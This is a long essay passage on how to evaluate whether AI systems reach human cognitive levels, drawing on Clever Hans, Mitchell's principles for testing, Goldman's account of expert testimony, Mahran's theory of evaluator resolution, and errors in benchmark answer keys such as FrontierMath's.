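Experimental psychologists learn to look for those other causes, and one of their standard cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse who lived in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. He answered by tapping a hoof, so when asked for three plus four, he tapped seven times.

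Melanie Mitchell tells the story of the horse Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a lecture she gave to AI researchers. People first suspected that the trainer was secretly signalling to Hans, but the horse could still answer when the trainer was away. In 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. It included the director of the Berlin zoo and a circus manager, so it had plenty of expertise in animals and tricks.

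By 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found the real explanation by changing the conditions of the test. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that people who knew the answer unconsciously changed their expression very slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and that Hans had learned to stop when he saw this. Pfungst's own expression changed even when he tried to keep a straight face.

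Sending the trainer away was a good control for fraud, but Hans's other questioners still knew the answers. A user can cue a chatbot similarly. Suppose she knows the answer to a physics problem, and replies "Are you sure?" whenever the model is wrong and "Great!" when it is right. The model will probably reach the right answer eventually, and she may give it credit for solving the problem. Pfungst's control of using a questioner who doesn't know the answer would work here too, because that person couldn't cue the model toward it.

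### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should adopt the habits that psychologists developed while studying animals and infants, and she sets them out as six principles. She begins with the human tendency to see human qualities everywhere, which researchers should watch for in themselves. For example, a baby's smile probably means the baby is happy, but the same expression on a monkey is a sign of terror, and on a robot it means only that a program has moved some motors.

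In her view, perhaps the most important principle is to be sceptical of every explanation, including one's own, and to design control experiments that test the alternatives. Her example is a 2007 study in which babies watched a puppet show about a circle with googly eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it back down. Almost all the babies then reached for the triangle. After checking that the babies didn't simply like upward movement, the researchers concluded that babies as young as six months prefer those who help others.

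In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill after the triangle had helped it. When they made it bounce in the square's scene instead, the babies preferred the square, and when it bounced in both scenes, they showed no preference. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have made the circle's goal unclear. In 2024 researchers repeated the original study with many more babies in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper.

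Mitchell's third principle is to vary the questions in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands them. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) describes a business-school professor who gave ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question. When Mitchell asked it a differently worded question about the same concept, its answer was incoherent. Models have improved enormously since then, but the method is just as useful.

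She also wants researchers to be curious about how a system gets its answers, as her team was when it asked for the rule behind each ConceptARC puzzle. Many young children can count aloud to ten before they understand that the numbers stand for quantities, so they may not know that six sweets are more than five.

Her fifth principle is to distinguish what a system can do from what it shows in a particular test. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to look or can't coordinate the movements. Similarly, several small language models in 2024 did badly when researchers asked them to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they gave to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical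 ones from ungrammatical ones.

Finally, Mitchell recommends studying mistakes and publishing disappointing results. GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was unusual text than when it was common text, even when the tasks were otherwise equivalent. This suggests that learning to predict text affected how the model solved problems. A score of 88% would not show this pattern, but examining the wrong answers would.

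These principles make mistakes less likely, but the puppet studies also show how long good experimenters can take to correct one. The first study had sensible controls, and the large replication came 17 years later. Language models may not stay available that long. GPT-4.5 wasn't available long enough for Jones and Bergen to include it in their longer conversations. Experiments on models can be much faster than experiments on babies, since a researcher can run a thousand variations overnight. But somebody still has to think of the right variation, as the second group did when it noticed the bouncing.

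### Babies haven't read the research

Tests from child psychology can mislead when the subject is a language model. In one such test, a bag is full of popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label, and the child has to say what Sam believes is in the bag. A child who answers "chocolate" understands that Sam can have a false belief. GPT-4 solved nearly all of 40 such problems, and the researcher who tested it took this as evidence that it could understand other people's minds.

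Mitchell reports that a second team then systematically altered the problems and concluded that GPT-4 and other models relied on "shallow heuristics". One possible alteration is to make the bag transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and "chocolate" is no longer the right answer. The team warned against using psychological tests designed for humans on AI models.

One difficulty is that the right controls depend on the subject. Pfungst had to hide the questioner's face because horses can read faces, and researchers studying babies had to control for bouncing because babies might enjoy it. Neither faces nor bouncing can influence a model that receives only text, but the model may have read hundreds of descriptions of the popcorn test, with the answer. A psychologist who used the standard controls for infants would miss this, one of the most likely explanations for a model's success.

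A test may also understate a model's ability. A model can't reach for a puppet, so a researcher has to replace the puppet show with a written story, and a model that fails may have misunderstood the story. This objection is a good reason not to reuse old tests unchanged. It has less force against Mitchell's principles, under which researchers look for other explanations that aren't specified in advance. Finding the likely explanations for a language model requires knowing how developers train and run it, so a psychologist may need an AI researcher's help.

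### Five people look at one claim

Suppose a company gives its model 500 written descriptions of patients. The model names the right disease in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for a group of doctors, and the company announces "human-level diagnosis". Each of the candidates would be likely to notice different faults:

| Evaluator | Might notice | Might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | The model gets confused when a patient describes symptoms vaguely | A confident diagnosis that is wrong |
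| Doctor | Some of the official answers are out of date | The cases came from a website in the model's training data |
| AI researcher | The leaked cases | The doctors had only two minutes for each case |
| Psychologist | The two-minute limit | The out-of-date answers |
| Philosopher | Naming a disease from a written summary is only part of diagnosing a patient | All of the factual problems above |

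These kinds of expertise overlap in practice, since a doctor may know a lot about experiments and a psychologist may build models. But none of the five experts is likely to find every fault alone.

Mitchell describes a real AI system that learned to recognise cancerous growths in photographs of skin. It relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because pictures of harmless growths usually didn't. A dermatologist could probably have explained why rulers appeared more often beside worrying growths, but to discover that the system was using them, someone also had to suspect a shortcut and test for it.

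Subject experts are essential when a test has no reliable answer key, because they can tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound. But a chemist who sees a model do excellent chemistry learns little about its memory or whether it can understand a children's story. This is a serious limitation when the claim covers almost all human cognitive tasks.

Journalists often quote surveys of AI researchers, who might seem the natural authorities on AI. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported that 76% of respondents to its survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a route to AGI, not the level of any existing system. A researcher can doubt that this route will work without having any opinion on how capable today's systems are.

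The survey suggests that few respondents thought scaling had already produced AGI. But it predates all the models of 2026, and the respondents may have defined AGI differently from one another. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said AGI might never happen and another said it already had. A poll can't settle a disagreement like that unless it specifies a model and a standard.

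Philosophers are most useful before and after the experiments. They can point out that a definition is circular, or that a conclusion about "intelligence" covers much more than the tasks tested. But they need an experiment to find out whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

### Choosing between experts

Most people who want to know whether AI has reached a human level will have to rely on experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two such experts without becoming an expert. He defines an expert as someone who knows a substantial number of truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly. By that definition, there may not yet be any experts on the cognitive level of language models, only experts on related subjects.

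Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use, the most obvious being the experts' arguments. Novices usually can't check statements that require specialised knowledge, which Goldman calls esoteric. An example is the claim that models answered medical questions correctly even when key inputs were missing. But anyone can check many of the other statements in this dispute, such as Daniel Story's complaint that Chen and colleagues set aside physical tasks.

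A novice can also watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, this is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't follow the answers. Goldman warns that a quick and polished reply may show only that someone is a skilled debater. Silence is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues' apparent silence about Maudlin's argument may only mean that they were busy with other things.

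A second kind of evidence is how many other experts agree. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each expert picks the right one 60% of the time. One expert's opinion makes that answer 60% likely to be right. If five experts reach the same answer independently, the odds in its favour are

(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

which is a probability of about 88%. But if four of them simply copied the fifth, the probability is still only 60%. Goldman makes this point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. AI researchers aren't slavish followers, but they do read many of the same papers and use many of the same benchmarks. Several hundred of them agreeing in a survey is therefore much weaker evidence than several hundred independent investigations would be.

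Credentials are a third kind, since a degree or a prize shows what other experts think of someone, but they don't help much here. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both received the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind language models. Yet Hinton said in 2023 that AI models were very close to being more intelligent than people, while LeCun dismisses the whole idea of general intelligence. Someone can be brilliant at building these systems without knowing how to design a fair comparison with people, and no established qualification covers both.

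Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is the experts' interests and biases. Companies can profit from a favourable verdict, and a professor who has argued for twenty years that neural networks can't reason would be embarrassed to be wrong. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, it is safer to rely on a procedure that limits bias than on an expert's good intentions. For example, graders could mark answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, much as Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answers.

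The last kind is an expert's track record, which in AI is not encouraging. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Turing's forecast for 2000 was also too early. In 1952 he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred, which may turn out to be too cautious.

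A track record is especially hard to establish for claims about a model's cognitive level. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking up on the day, but no later event will reveal what level GPT-4 was "really" at in 2023. Experts can, however, make narrower predictions, such as that a model will fail when the alphabet changes or that it will finish a new game in fewer moves than most people. Novices can check these, and they have good reason to trust an expert who often gets them right over one who only makes broad claims about intelligence.

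One objection to Goldman is that using his five kinds of evidence well takes some expertise. A novice would have to know a good deal about a field, for example, to tell whether two of its researchers reached their views independently. The objection is probably right about close cases. It has less force when a novice only has to notice that an expert works for the company whose model is under discussion, or that a prediction failed.

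### Talking about a field without practising it

A panel with one person from each discipline would cover most of the gaps, but only if its members understood each other. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it without being able to do it oneself. An experienced science journalist or laboratory manager may have a lot of interactional expertise.

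Collins acquired this kind of expertise himself during many years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a version of the imitation game, he and one of the physicists answered technical questions in writing, and most of the specialists who compared the answers couldn't tell which were Collins's. Collins and Evans think such expertise comes mainly from long conversation with practitioners, and that reading their papers is not enough.

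A psychologist on the panel therefore needs to know enough about language models to ask whether the test questions were in the training data, and to recognise an evasive answer, but she doesn't need to be able to train a model. The AI researcher similarly needs to understand why it matters that the doctors had only two minutes. People can learn this much about a neighbouring field far more quickly than they could qualify in it.

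The distinction also reveals a weakness in tests based only on conversation. Collins could discuss gravitational waves like a physicist, but he couldn't have built a detector or analysed its data. A language model learns largely from what people have written, so it might also be better at discussing a job than at doing it. To find out, the panel would have to give it a real task, such as analysing a month of raw measurements from a detector.

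## Must an evaluator be more capable than what it evaluates?

A panel with the right mix of training might still be less able than the model it examines. That does not always disqualify the panel, although some people think that nobody can mark an exam they would fail themselves. Football referees play far worse than the footballers they referee, and few restaurant critics could run the kitchens they review. How capable an evaluator needs to be depends on which of its three jobs it is doing and on whether anything besides its own opinion can settle who is right.

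### Telling a doctor from an impostor

Plato's *Charmides* contains an old argument that a judge needs to be knowledgeable. In it, Socrates and Critias try to define temperance, a virtue that combines self-control with good sense. Critias suggests that temperance is knowledge about knowledge. A person who had it would know what he knew and didn't know, and could judge the same in others. He would be an ideal evaluator, able to examine any expert without sharing the expert's training.

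Socrates replies that such a person could tell at most that someone knew something, but not what they knew. We know about health through medicine and about harmony through music, and knowledge about knowledge includes neither. To find out whether a man who calls himself a doctor really is one, this person would have to watch him deal with health and disease, and judge whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Socrates asks who could do that without knowing medicine, and answers, "Nobody at all, it would seem, but a doctor".

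Socrates' argument requires an evaluator to know the subject, but not to be more capable than whoever is being evaluated. An ordinary village doctor could expose an impostor and also recognise that a brilliant surgeon wasn't one. But the argument counts against the idea of a general expert in evaluation. If Socrates is right, a psychologist with excellent methods but no knowledge of physics can't tell whether a model understands physics.

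But Socrates considers only the doctor's words and actions and ignores the results. Suppose a town randomly assigns a hundred patients with the same fever to two healers, 50 to each. If 45 of one healer's patients recover and only 30 of the other's, the difference is very unlikely to be luck, and the person who ran the comparison can tell this without knowing any medicine. She has learned which healer is better at treating this fever, but not whether he understands it, since he may just be following a good recipe he inherited.

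Plato may not have meant the argument to succeed. Rasmussen, in a doctoral thesis, calls the refutation of Critias only apparent and thinks Plato is challenging readers to find the fault in the model of knowledge behind it. Socrates later suggests more modestly that knowledge about knowledge might help someone who has also learned a subject to examine other people in it more reliably. For example, a physicist who had learned some of Mitchell's principles might be a more reliable examiner in physics.

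### Do people who can't do a task judge it badly?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how well they thought they had done. On a logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter were at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. They argued that people need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one, so those who lack it make mistakes and can't see them.

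Much of this pattern could come from statistics alone. Suppose a hundred people of exactly equal ability take a short test, so their scores differ only by luck. They all guess they are at the 60th percentile, because people tend to think they are a little above average. The bottom quarter by score will average about the 12th percentile and seem to overestimate themselves by 48 points. The top quarter will average about the 88th and seem to underestimate themselves by 28. A graph of these results would look much like the famous one, even though everyone in the group is equally skilled and equally perceptive.

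The tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves is a case of regression to the mean. A very low score is usually partly bad luck, so a person's estimate of their own ability will tend to be higher. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that test scales have limits, so someone who scores zero can only err by overestimating their score. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports similar doubts about comparing quarters of a group ranked by score.

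Regression doesn't explain all the results in Kruger and Dunning's original paper. According to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, the third and fourth studies are evidence against that explanation. In the third, students who were weak at grammar were also less accurate at grading other people's grammar tests. An evaluator of AI also grades someone else's work, so this result is more relevant here than the better-known finding about how people rate themselves.

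In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues used one set of questions to measure each person's skill and another to measure their errors in judging themselves, so as to separate skill from luck. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that asked which of two shapes was missing from a grid. Each person attempted 48 puzzles to establish their skill, then 90 more, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of the 90.

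The least skilled people still overestimated their results the most, but they were less confident than the best solvers. They used the information they had equally well, but had less of it. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that this famous pattern comes from poor scores combined with vague, generally optimistic guesses, rather than from a special lack of insight.

Poor solvers in the study were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This supports the part of the theory that matters for evaluators, although the study refutes the popular idea that incompetent people are too incompetent to notice their incompetence. McIntosh and colleagues observe that a person who has too little information to find the correct answers, and gets no feedback, also has too little to know which of their answers are correct.

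Carro and colleagues report that when one AI system grades another, the grader is "typically expected to be more capable" than the system it grades. They cite earlier work for this and give no argument of their own. The expectation is impossible to meet for the best model at any given time, because no more capable model exists to grade it. A strict version of the rule would also mean that nobody could ever have identified the best chess player in the world.

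### Finding an answer and checking it

Which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to make 8,051? Someone who tries dividing by each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to reach 83, which works:

8,051 = 83 × 97

Checking a proposed factorization of a number into two factors takes a single multiplication. As the numbers grow, finding the factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them. If the factors are primes with several hundred digits each, a laptop can multiply them almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover them from their product in a practical amount of time with today's computers. A schoolchild with a laptop could perfectly grade the answers of a system that could do so, even though the system would be better at this task than every living mathematician.

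In the shape puzzles, recognising the right answer took the same insight as finding it. In factoring, however, an evaluator can check an answer by a method unrelated to the one used to find it. The dual burden disappears whenever such a method exists.

Some answers are much harder to check. Suppose the model says that no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,053. This is true, but the grader has no factors to multiply as a check. A grader who knows only ordinary arithmetic has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as answering the question from scratch. Many practical claims are like this. If a lawyer says that a contract has no loopholes, other people have to search the whole contract themselves or trust her, whereas they could check a loophole she pointed out by reading the clause.

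There is rarely a quick way to check an essay or a business plan. A mathematical proof is easier to check if someone writes it in a formal language, because a computer can then check it line by line. An evaluator can therefore be much less capable than the system it grades on some tasks, but not necessarily on every task. Experimenters have also tried giving less informed judges various kinds of help.

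### Ranking players who are better than any judge

Games allow people to rank players without judging the quality of any move. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known system for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts their results. If the players' ratings are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁) / 400))

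where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If the first player is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, and

*E* = 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91

After the game, the system moves the first player's rating toward the actual result:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

*S* is the score and *K* is a constant, such as 20. A player rated 2400 who beats one rated 2000 gains only about 2 points, because she was likely to win. If she loses, she drops about 18.

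The strongest chess programs play far better than any human, but they can still be rated from the games they play against one another. The person who records the result only has to recognise checkmate, which a child can learn in an afternoon. ARC-AGI-3 similarly counts a model's moves, so scoring it doesn't require skill at the games.

A rating assumes that one number can describe a player's strength. Suppose program X always beats Y, Y always beats Z, and Z always beats X. If they all play each other equally often, their ratings will stay about equal, and the formula will give each side an even chance in games whose results are certain. An evaluator who looks only at the ratings would miss this pattern. Ratings are also relative, so if a group of models play only one another, their ratings don't show how they compare with people.

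Ratings lose their main advantage when no objective result, such as checkmate, determines the winner. Carro and colleagues mention Elo as a common way to turn judgements about which of two answers is better into a ranking of models. A win then means only that a judge preferred one answer. If the judges can't tell a correct proof from a convincing but faulty one, a model that writes convincing proofs will rise in the ranking whether or not they are correct. Collecting more votes from the same judges will reduce the random noise in the ranking but won't correct this error.

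A judge can work well on weak entries and fail on strong ones, as happened in a contest for AI systems that produce teaching videos. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) reports that an AI judge reliably picked out clearly weak videos but gave all ten shortlisted systems close to the maximum score of 5. Its ranking of those ten correlated at −0.17 with the ranking from a crowd of human voters, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The judge's top two systems finished eighth and tenth with the crowd.

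The judge's scores were stable when it marked the same videos again, so its disagreement with the voters wasn't just random error. It consistently missed what they cared about. The voters may also have been wrong, because people can enjoy one video more and learn more from another. Testing students after each video would measure what they learned without relying on either opinion.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

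The AI judge in the video contest couldn't detect differences among the best entries. *What Lies Beyond Perception*, an October 2026 preprint by Ahmed Mahran of the software company Incorta, builds a mathematical theory of evaluation around this idea of limited resolution.

Mahran describes every evaluator and every examinee by the inputs it can't tell apart. If *P*(*s*) is what an agent perceives when it receives the input *s*, then two inputs *s* and *t* look identical to it when

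*P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*)

Inputs that look identical to an agent form a cell, and the separate cells together form a partition of the full set of inputs. The agent can tell only which cell an input belongs to. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

The theory's one axiom is that an agent's behaviour depends on an input only through what the agent perceives. An agent must therefore respond in the same way to any two inputs in the same cell. This applies to both an examinee's answers and an evaluator's verdicts.

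Suppose there are six cards in slightly different shades of grey, numbered from 1 (the lightest) to 6 (the darkest). Evaluator A can distinguish only light, medium and dark, so it cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, or 5 from 6. In what Mahran calls the echo test, A shows the examinee a card, asks for one of the same shade, and accepts any card that A cannot tell apart from the one it showed.

The first examinee has worse eyesight and sees only two shades. It can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, or 4, 5 and 6. It therefore has to give the same reply to card 2 and card 3. But A wants a light card in return for the 2 and a medium card for the 3, and no card looks both light and medium to A, so the examinee must fail on at least one of them. Its best strategy is to return a 1 for every card that looks pale and a 6 for every card that looks dark. It will then get 1, 2, 5 and 6 right and 3 and 4 wrong, scoring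 four out of six.

Another examinee can tell all six shades apart. It always returns the card it received and scores six out of six. A third examinee has the same eyesight as A. It returns a 1 for a light card, a 3 for a medium one and a 5 for a dark one, and it also scores six out of six. When A shows these two examinees card 2, one returns a 2 and the other a 1, but A sees only a light card from each.

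A can therefore conclude from a perfect score that an examinee can distinguish at least the three shades that A can. The examinee might distinguish six shades or sixty, and A has no way to find out. This is Mahran's one-sided bound, in which passing establishes a minimum level of ability but not a maximum.

More rounds of the test wouldn't help. Mahran proves that, under mild conditions, no other test that A can grade by its own perception would reveal more about what an examinee can distinguish. If the examinee fails, A learns something only if the examinee was trying and understood what A would accept. Even then, A learns only that the examinee can't tell apart some pair of cards that A can, and the examinee may still be much better than A at distinguishing other cards.

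### A panel that sees more than its members

Evaluator B sees the cards differently. It can pick out the lightest and the darkest, but merges 2 with 3 and 4 with 5:

| Card | What A sees | What B sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | White |
| 2 | Light | Pale |
| 3 | Medium | Pale |
| 4 | Medium | Deep |
| 5 | Dark | Deep |
| 6 | Dark | Black |

A sees three shades and B sees four, but no two rows of the table are the same, so the two evaluators can identify all six cards by comparing notes. They can also now tell apart the two examinees who had perfect scores. When the examinee with A's eyesight receives card 2 and returns card 1, A accepts it, but B sees a white card where it expected a pale one. The examinee who sees all six shades passes with both evaluators, so the panel has confirmed that this examinee has sharper eyesight than either of its members.

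According to Mahran, an extra evaluator improves a panel's resolution only if it can tell apart two things that no existing member can. Ten more copies of an existing member would add nothing. Asking one AI judge repeatedly also adds no resolution, though averaging its answers may reduce random errors. A psychologist who joins nine physicists could add more than a tenth physicist would, even if she is the panel's weakest member at physics.

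How the members combine their observations also matters. If three evaluators like A and one like B took a majority vote, they would pass the examinee who returned card 1 for card 2. The panel benefits from B only if it takes a single well-founded objection seriously.

The table also shows a problem with asking which evaluator is "more capable". A can separate cards 2 and 3 but not 1 and 2, while B can separate 1 and 2 but not 2 and 3, so neither is sharper overall. Mahran expects this to be typical of agents that are built differently, which would include people and language models. A person may notice that a joke is cruel when a model doesn't, and a model may catch a contradiction between pages 12 and 400 of a report that a person misses.

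Mahran gives another example that is closer to real grading. A judge looks at worked solutions, each with sound or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. There are twenty combinations, but a judge who reads only the final answer sees ten. No instructions, however long, will help that judge tell an examinee who follows the reasoning from one who ignores it. A second judge who reads only the reasoning would solve the problem. The ConceptARC researchers did something similar when they asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid.

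So the theory partly supports the idea that an evaluator must be more capable than what it evaluates. To confirm that a model can make a distinction, one panel member, or several together, must be able to make it too, but no member needs to be better than the model in general.

### How far the theory reaches

Telling things apart is necessary for competence but doesn't guarantee it. If two questions have different correct answers and a model can't distinguish them, it will get at least one wrong. A photocopier would pass the echo test because it returns an exact copy of whatever it receives, but it has no other skill. Similarly, anyone who can read can see that 8,051 and 8,053 are different numbers without being able to factor either.

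This is a serious limitation for language models, which can usually repeat a short text word for word. By Mahran's definition, a model that does this can tell all such texts apart, so it is at least as sharp as any evaluator of them. Mahran acknowledges that the model's mistakes must then be failures of competence, which the theory doesn't measure. The guarantee that a weaker examinee will fail is therefore of little practical use for the systems most people want to evaluate. The limit on evaluators is less affected, because a judge who can't tell a good proof from a bad one still can't mark proofs, however well the model copies text.

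The theory also assumes that perception is all or nothing. A real evaluator might tell cards 2 and 3 apart 80% of the time, and Mahran leaves open whether the results hold in such cases. The examinee can't remember earlier questions. If its replies are random, it might pass by luck, but Mahran shows that its chance of passing on both cards of a pair it can't distinguish is at most ¼. If A tests each card *m* times, the chance falls to at most (¼)^*m*, or about one in a thousand after five repetitions.

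The evaluator also has to test every input, or at least both members of some pair that the examinee merges. Testing every input is easy with six cards but impossible with all the questions someone could ask a language model, and the theory gives no estimate of how many would be enough. The proofs are short and the mathematics is fairly standard. The paper reports no new experiments, so it is not yet clear how useful the theory will be for predicting real judges' mistakes.

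Mahran also argues that evaluators can't find their own blind spots unaided. If A sees card 1 and later card 2, A mistakes them for the same card. A can learn that the cards differ only from someone who sees the difference, and that person's eyesight also has limits. Checking that an evaluator is good enough would therefore require a sharper evaluator, which would also need checking, and so on without end.

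This regress is less worrying in practice than it sounds, because an evaluator can use instruments. Few people can feel the difference between 37.0°C and 37.3°C, but anyone can read it from a thermometer. Mahran lets whoever applies the theory decide where an agent begins and ends, so a person with a thermometer can count as a single, more discerning evaluator. Evaluators can also check instruments against one another, for example by comparing thermometers of different designs. Agreement among them is good evidence that they are accurate, and scientists rarely have better evidence, though it isn't proof.

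### Setting the tasks

A person can set a problem that is far too hard for them to solve by starting from the answer. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8,051 already knows its factors. The same method works with numbers that nobody else can factor. Someone who hides a mistake in a long computer program also knows where it is, even if they could never have found it in another person's code.

Most expert tasks can't be worked backwards so neatly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that questions hard enough to distinguish frontier models have to come from the few people who combine deep knowledge of a field, judgement they can't reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and the ability to design a valid test. Ten thousand less expert question writers wouldn't replace a hundred such people, because most of the larger group's questions would be easy or moderately difficult,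 and every frontier model would get them right.

This only partly supports the view that an evaluator must be more capable than what it evaluates. The paper stresses that a distinguished professional who knows little about AI would be bad at the job, so ability in the field isn't enough. Question writers also don't need to be better than the model at everything. To defeat the leading models, each specialist who wrote for Humanity's Last Exam had to know more than the models about only one small topic, such as a hummingbird's tail.

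Exposing a weakness takes even less expertise. A ten-year-old can fairly test a model's memory by asking it to remember a secret word until the next day. Showing that a model has no important weaknesses is much harder, which is the difficulty with Legg's proposed test.

### Marking the answers

The case that an evaluator need not be more capable than what it evaluates is strongest for marking. As with the physics quiz, a marker who has an answer key, a quick check or a clear outcome needs almost no ability in the subject. But someone had to write the answer key, and if it contains mistakes, a model more capable than the key's author will lose points for correct answers.

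Without any of these aids, the marker has to recognise quality, and Socrates's argument regains much of its force. A music teacher can often tell which of two concert pianists is better even if both play better than she does, but she may not be able to choose between the two best pianists in the world. The AI judge of teaching videos failed at roughly this kind of comparison. A theorem also limits how much human marking an AI judge can replace when the judge is weaker than the model it grades.

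Choosing a more capable evaluator doesn't always fix the problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of judging AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) on 120 episodes from the benchmark tau2-bench. In ten episodes, the agent committed to an action too early, and two AI judges passed all ten. The researchers then tried stronger models as judges. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not significantly better than a check aimed specifically at the moment an agent commits to an action.

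Giving that model the rules the agents were supposed to follow made its judgements worse, because it became too strict. On one measure, its score fell by 0.156 to 0.580. With only 120 episodes, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the stronger judge. Still, it suggests that looking in the right place can matter as much as general ability, as one would expect from Mahran's theory.

### Working out what produced the answers

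Verifying an answer doesn't show what ability produced it, so the argument that an evaluator need not be more capable than what it evaluates is weaker when the evaluator has to judge cognition. Suppose three people are asked to factor 8,051, and each answers 83 × 97. One divided 8,051 by primes until she reached 83. Another noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The third found the answer on a website. A marker who checks the answer by multiplying the two numbers will give all three full marks without learning how any of them got it.

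A good evaluator could find out by asking them to factor two more numbers. The number 8,057 is 7 × 1,151. The first person will get it on her fourth division, but the second will struggle because his trick is slow when the factors are far apart. The number 9,991 is 97 × 103, or 100² − 3². The second person may see this at once, while the first needs 25 divisions. The third person will probably fail on both, unless the website lists those numbers too.

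The evaluator who designs this test doesn't have to be faster than any of the three. She can write both questions by multiplying, but she has to know that there are two methods and that different numbers are hard for each. Jo and Wilson (2025) make a similar point about benchmarks in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. They argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability is already relying on a theory of what that capability is. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the assumptions behind it.

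The best reason to think that a judge of cognition needs to be at least as capable as its subject is that a model might use a method no human has ever thought of. An evaluator wouldn't know which numbers are hard for such a method, and might mistake a narrow trick for general mathematical ability. Psychologists have had little practice with this problem, since babies and horses don't usually solve puzzles in ways the experimenter can't understand.

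Controls help because they can rule out a whole class of explanations at once. A newly written problem rules out copying the answer from any website. When Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer, he ruled out every way they could have given it to Hans, including ways he hadn't imagined. An evaluator can use the same controls on a model that is much better at the task than she is.

But ruling out copying and cues still leaves many possible methods, some more general than others. To find out how general a model's method is, the evaluator has to keep changing the problem and see where the model begins to fail. If she can't think of the change that would expose a trick, the model will keep passing, and she will have the same evidence as if it understood the subject. Rating a chess program doesn't require this kind of testing, because the rating is only a claim about winning games.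 A claim that a model has reached a human cognitive level also covers problems that nobody has given it yet, so the evaluator has to predict how it would do on those.

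## How do people check work that is beyond them, and how well does it go?

To predict how a model will do on new problems, an evaluator has to know how it did on old ones. On the hardest tests, people often grade the answers wrong. Nobody disputes the net force in the physics quiz, but a research-level mathematics problem can take a specialist several days, and the person who wrote the answer key may be the only one who has worked through it.

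### Wrong answer keys

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all 350 of the original FrontierMath problems, and early human reviews suggested that only about one in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. Epoch released a corrected edition in June 2026, after repairing 135 problems and removing 12.

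Publishing a problem didn't guarantee that anyone would check it. Epoch's first public example contained a nonsensical formula, and apparently nobody told the problem's author until the person who posted *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* on the forum LessWrong noticed it.

In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags before Epoch published new scores. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by the newsletter writer abvx, lists typical mistakes, such as a lost minus sign, a count off by one, or a correct solution copied wrongly into the checking software. Mistakes like these are easier to confirm than to find, so the experts could still recognise errors they had missed once they were pointed out.

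Wrong keys cap the score of a capable model and can also put a weaker one ahead of it. Let *e* be the share of questions with wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on the other questions, and *m* how often its answer happens to match a wrong key. Its score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + *me*

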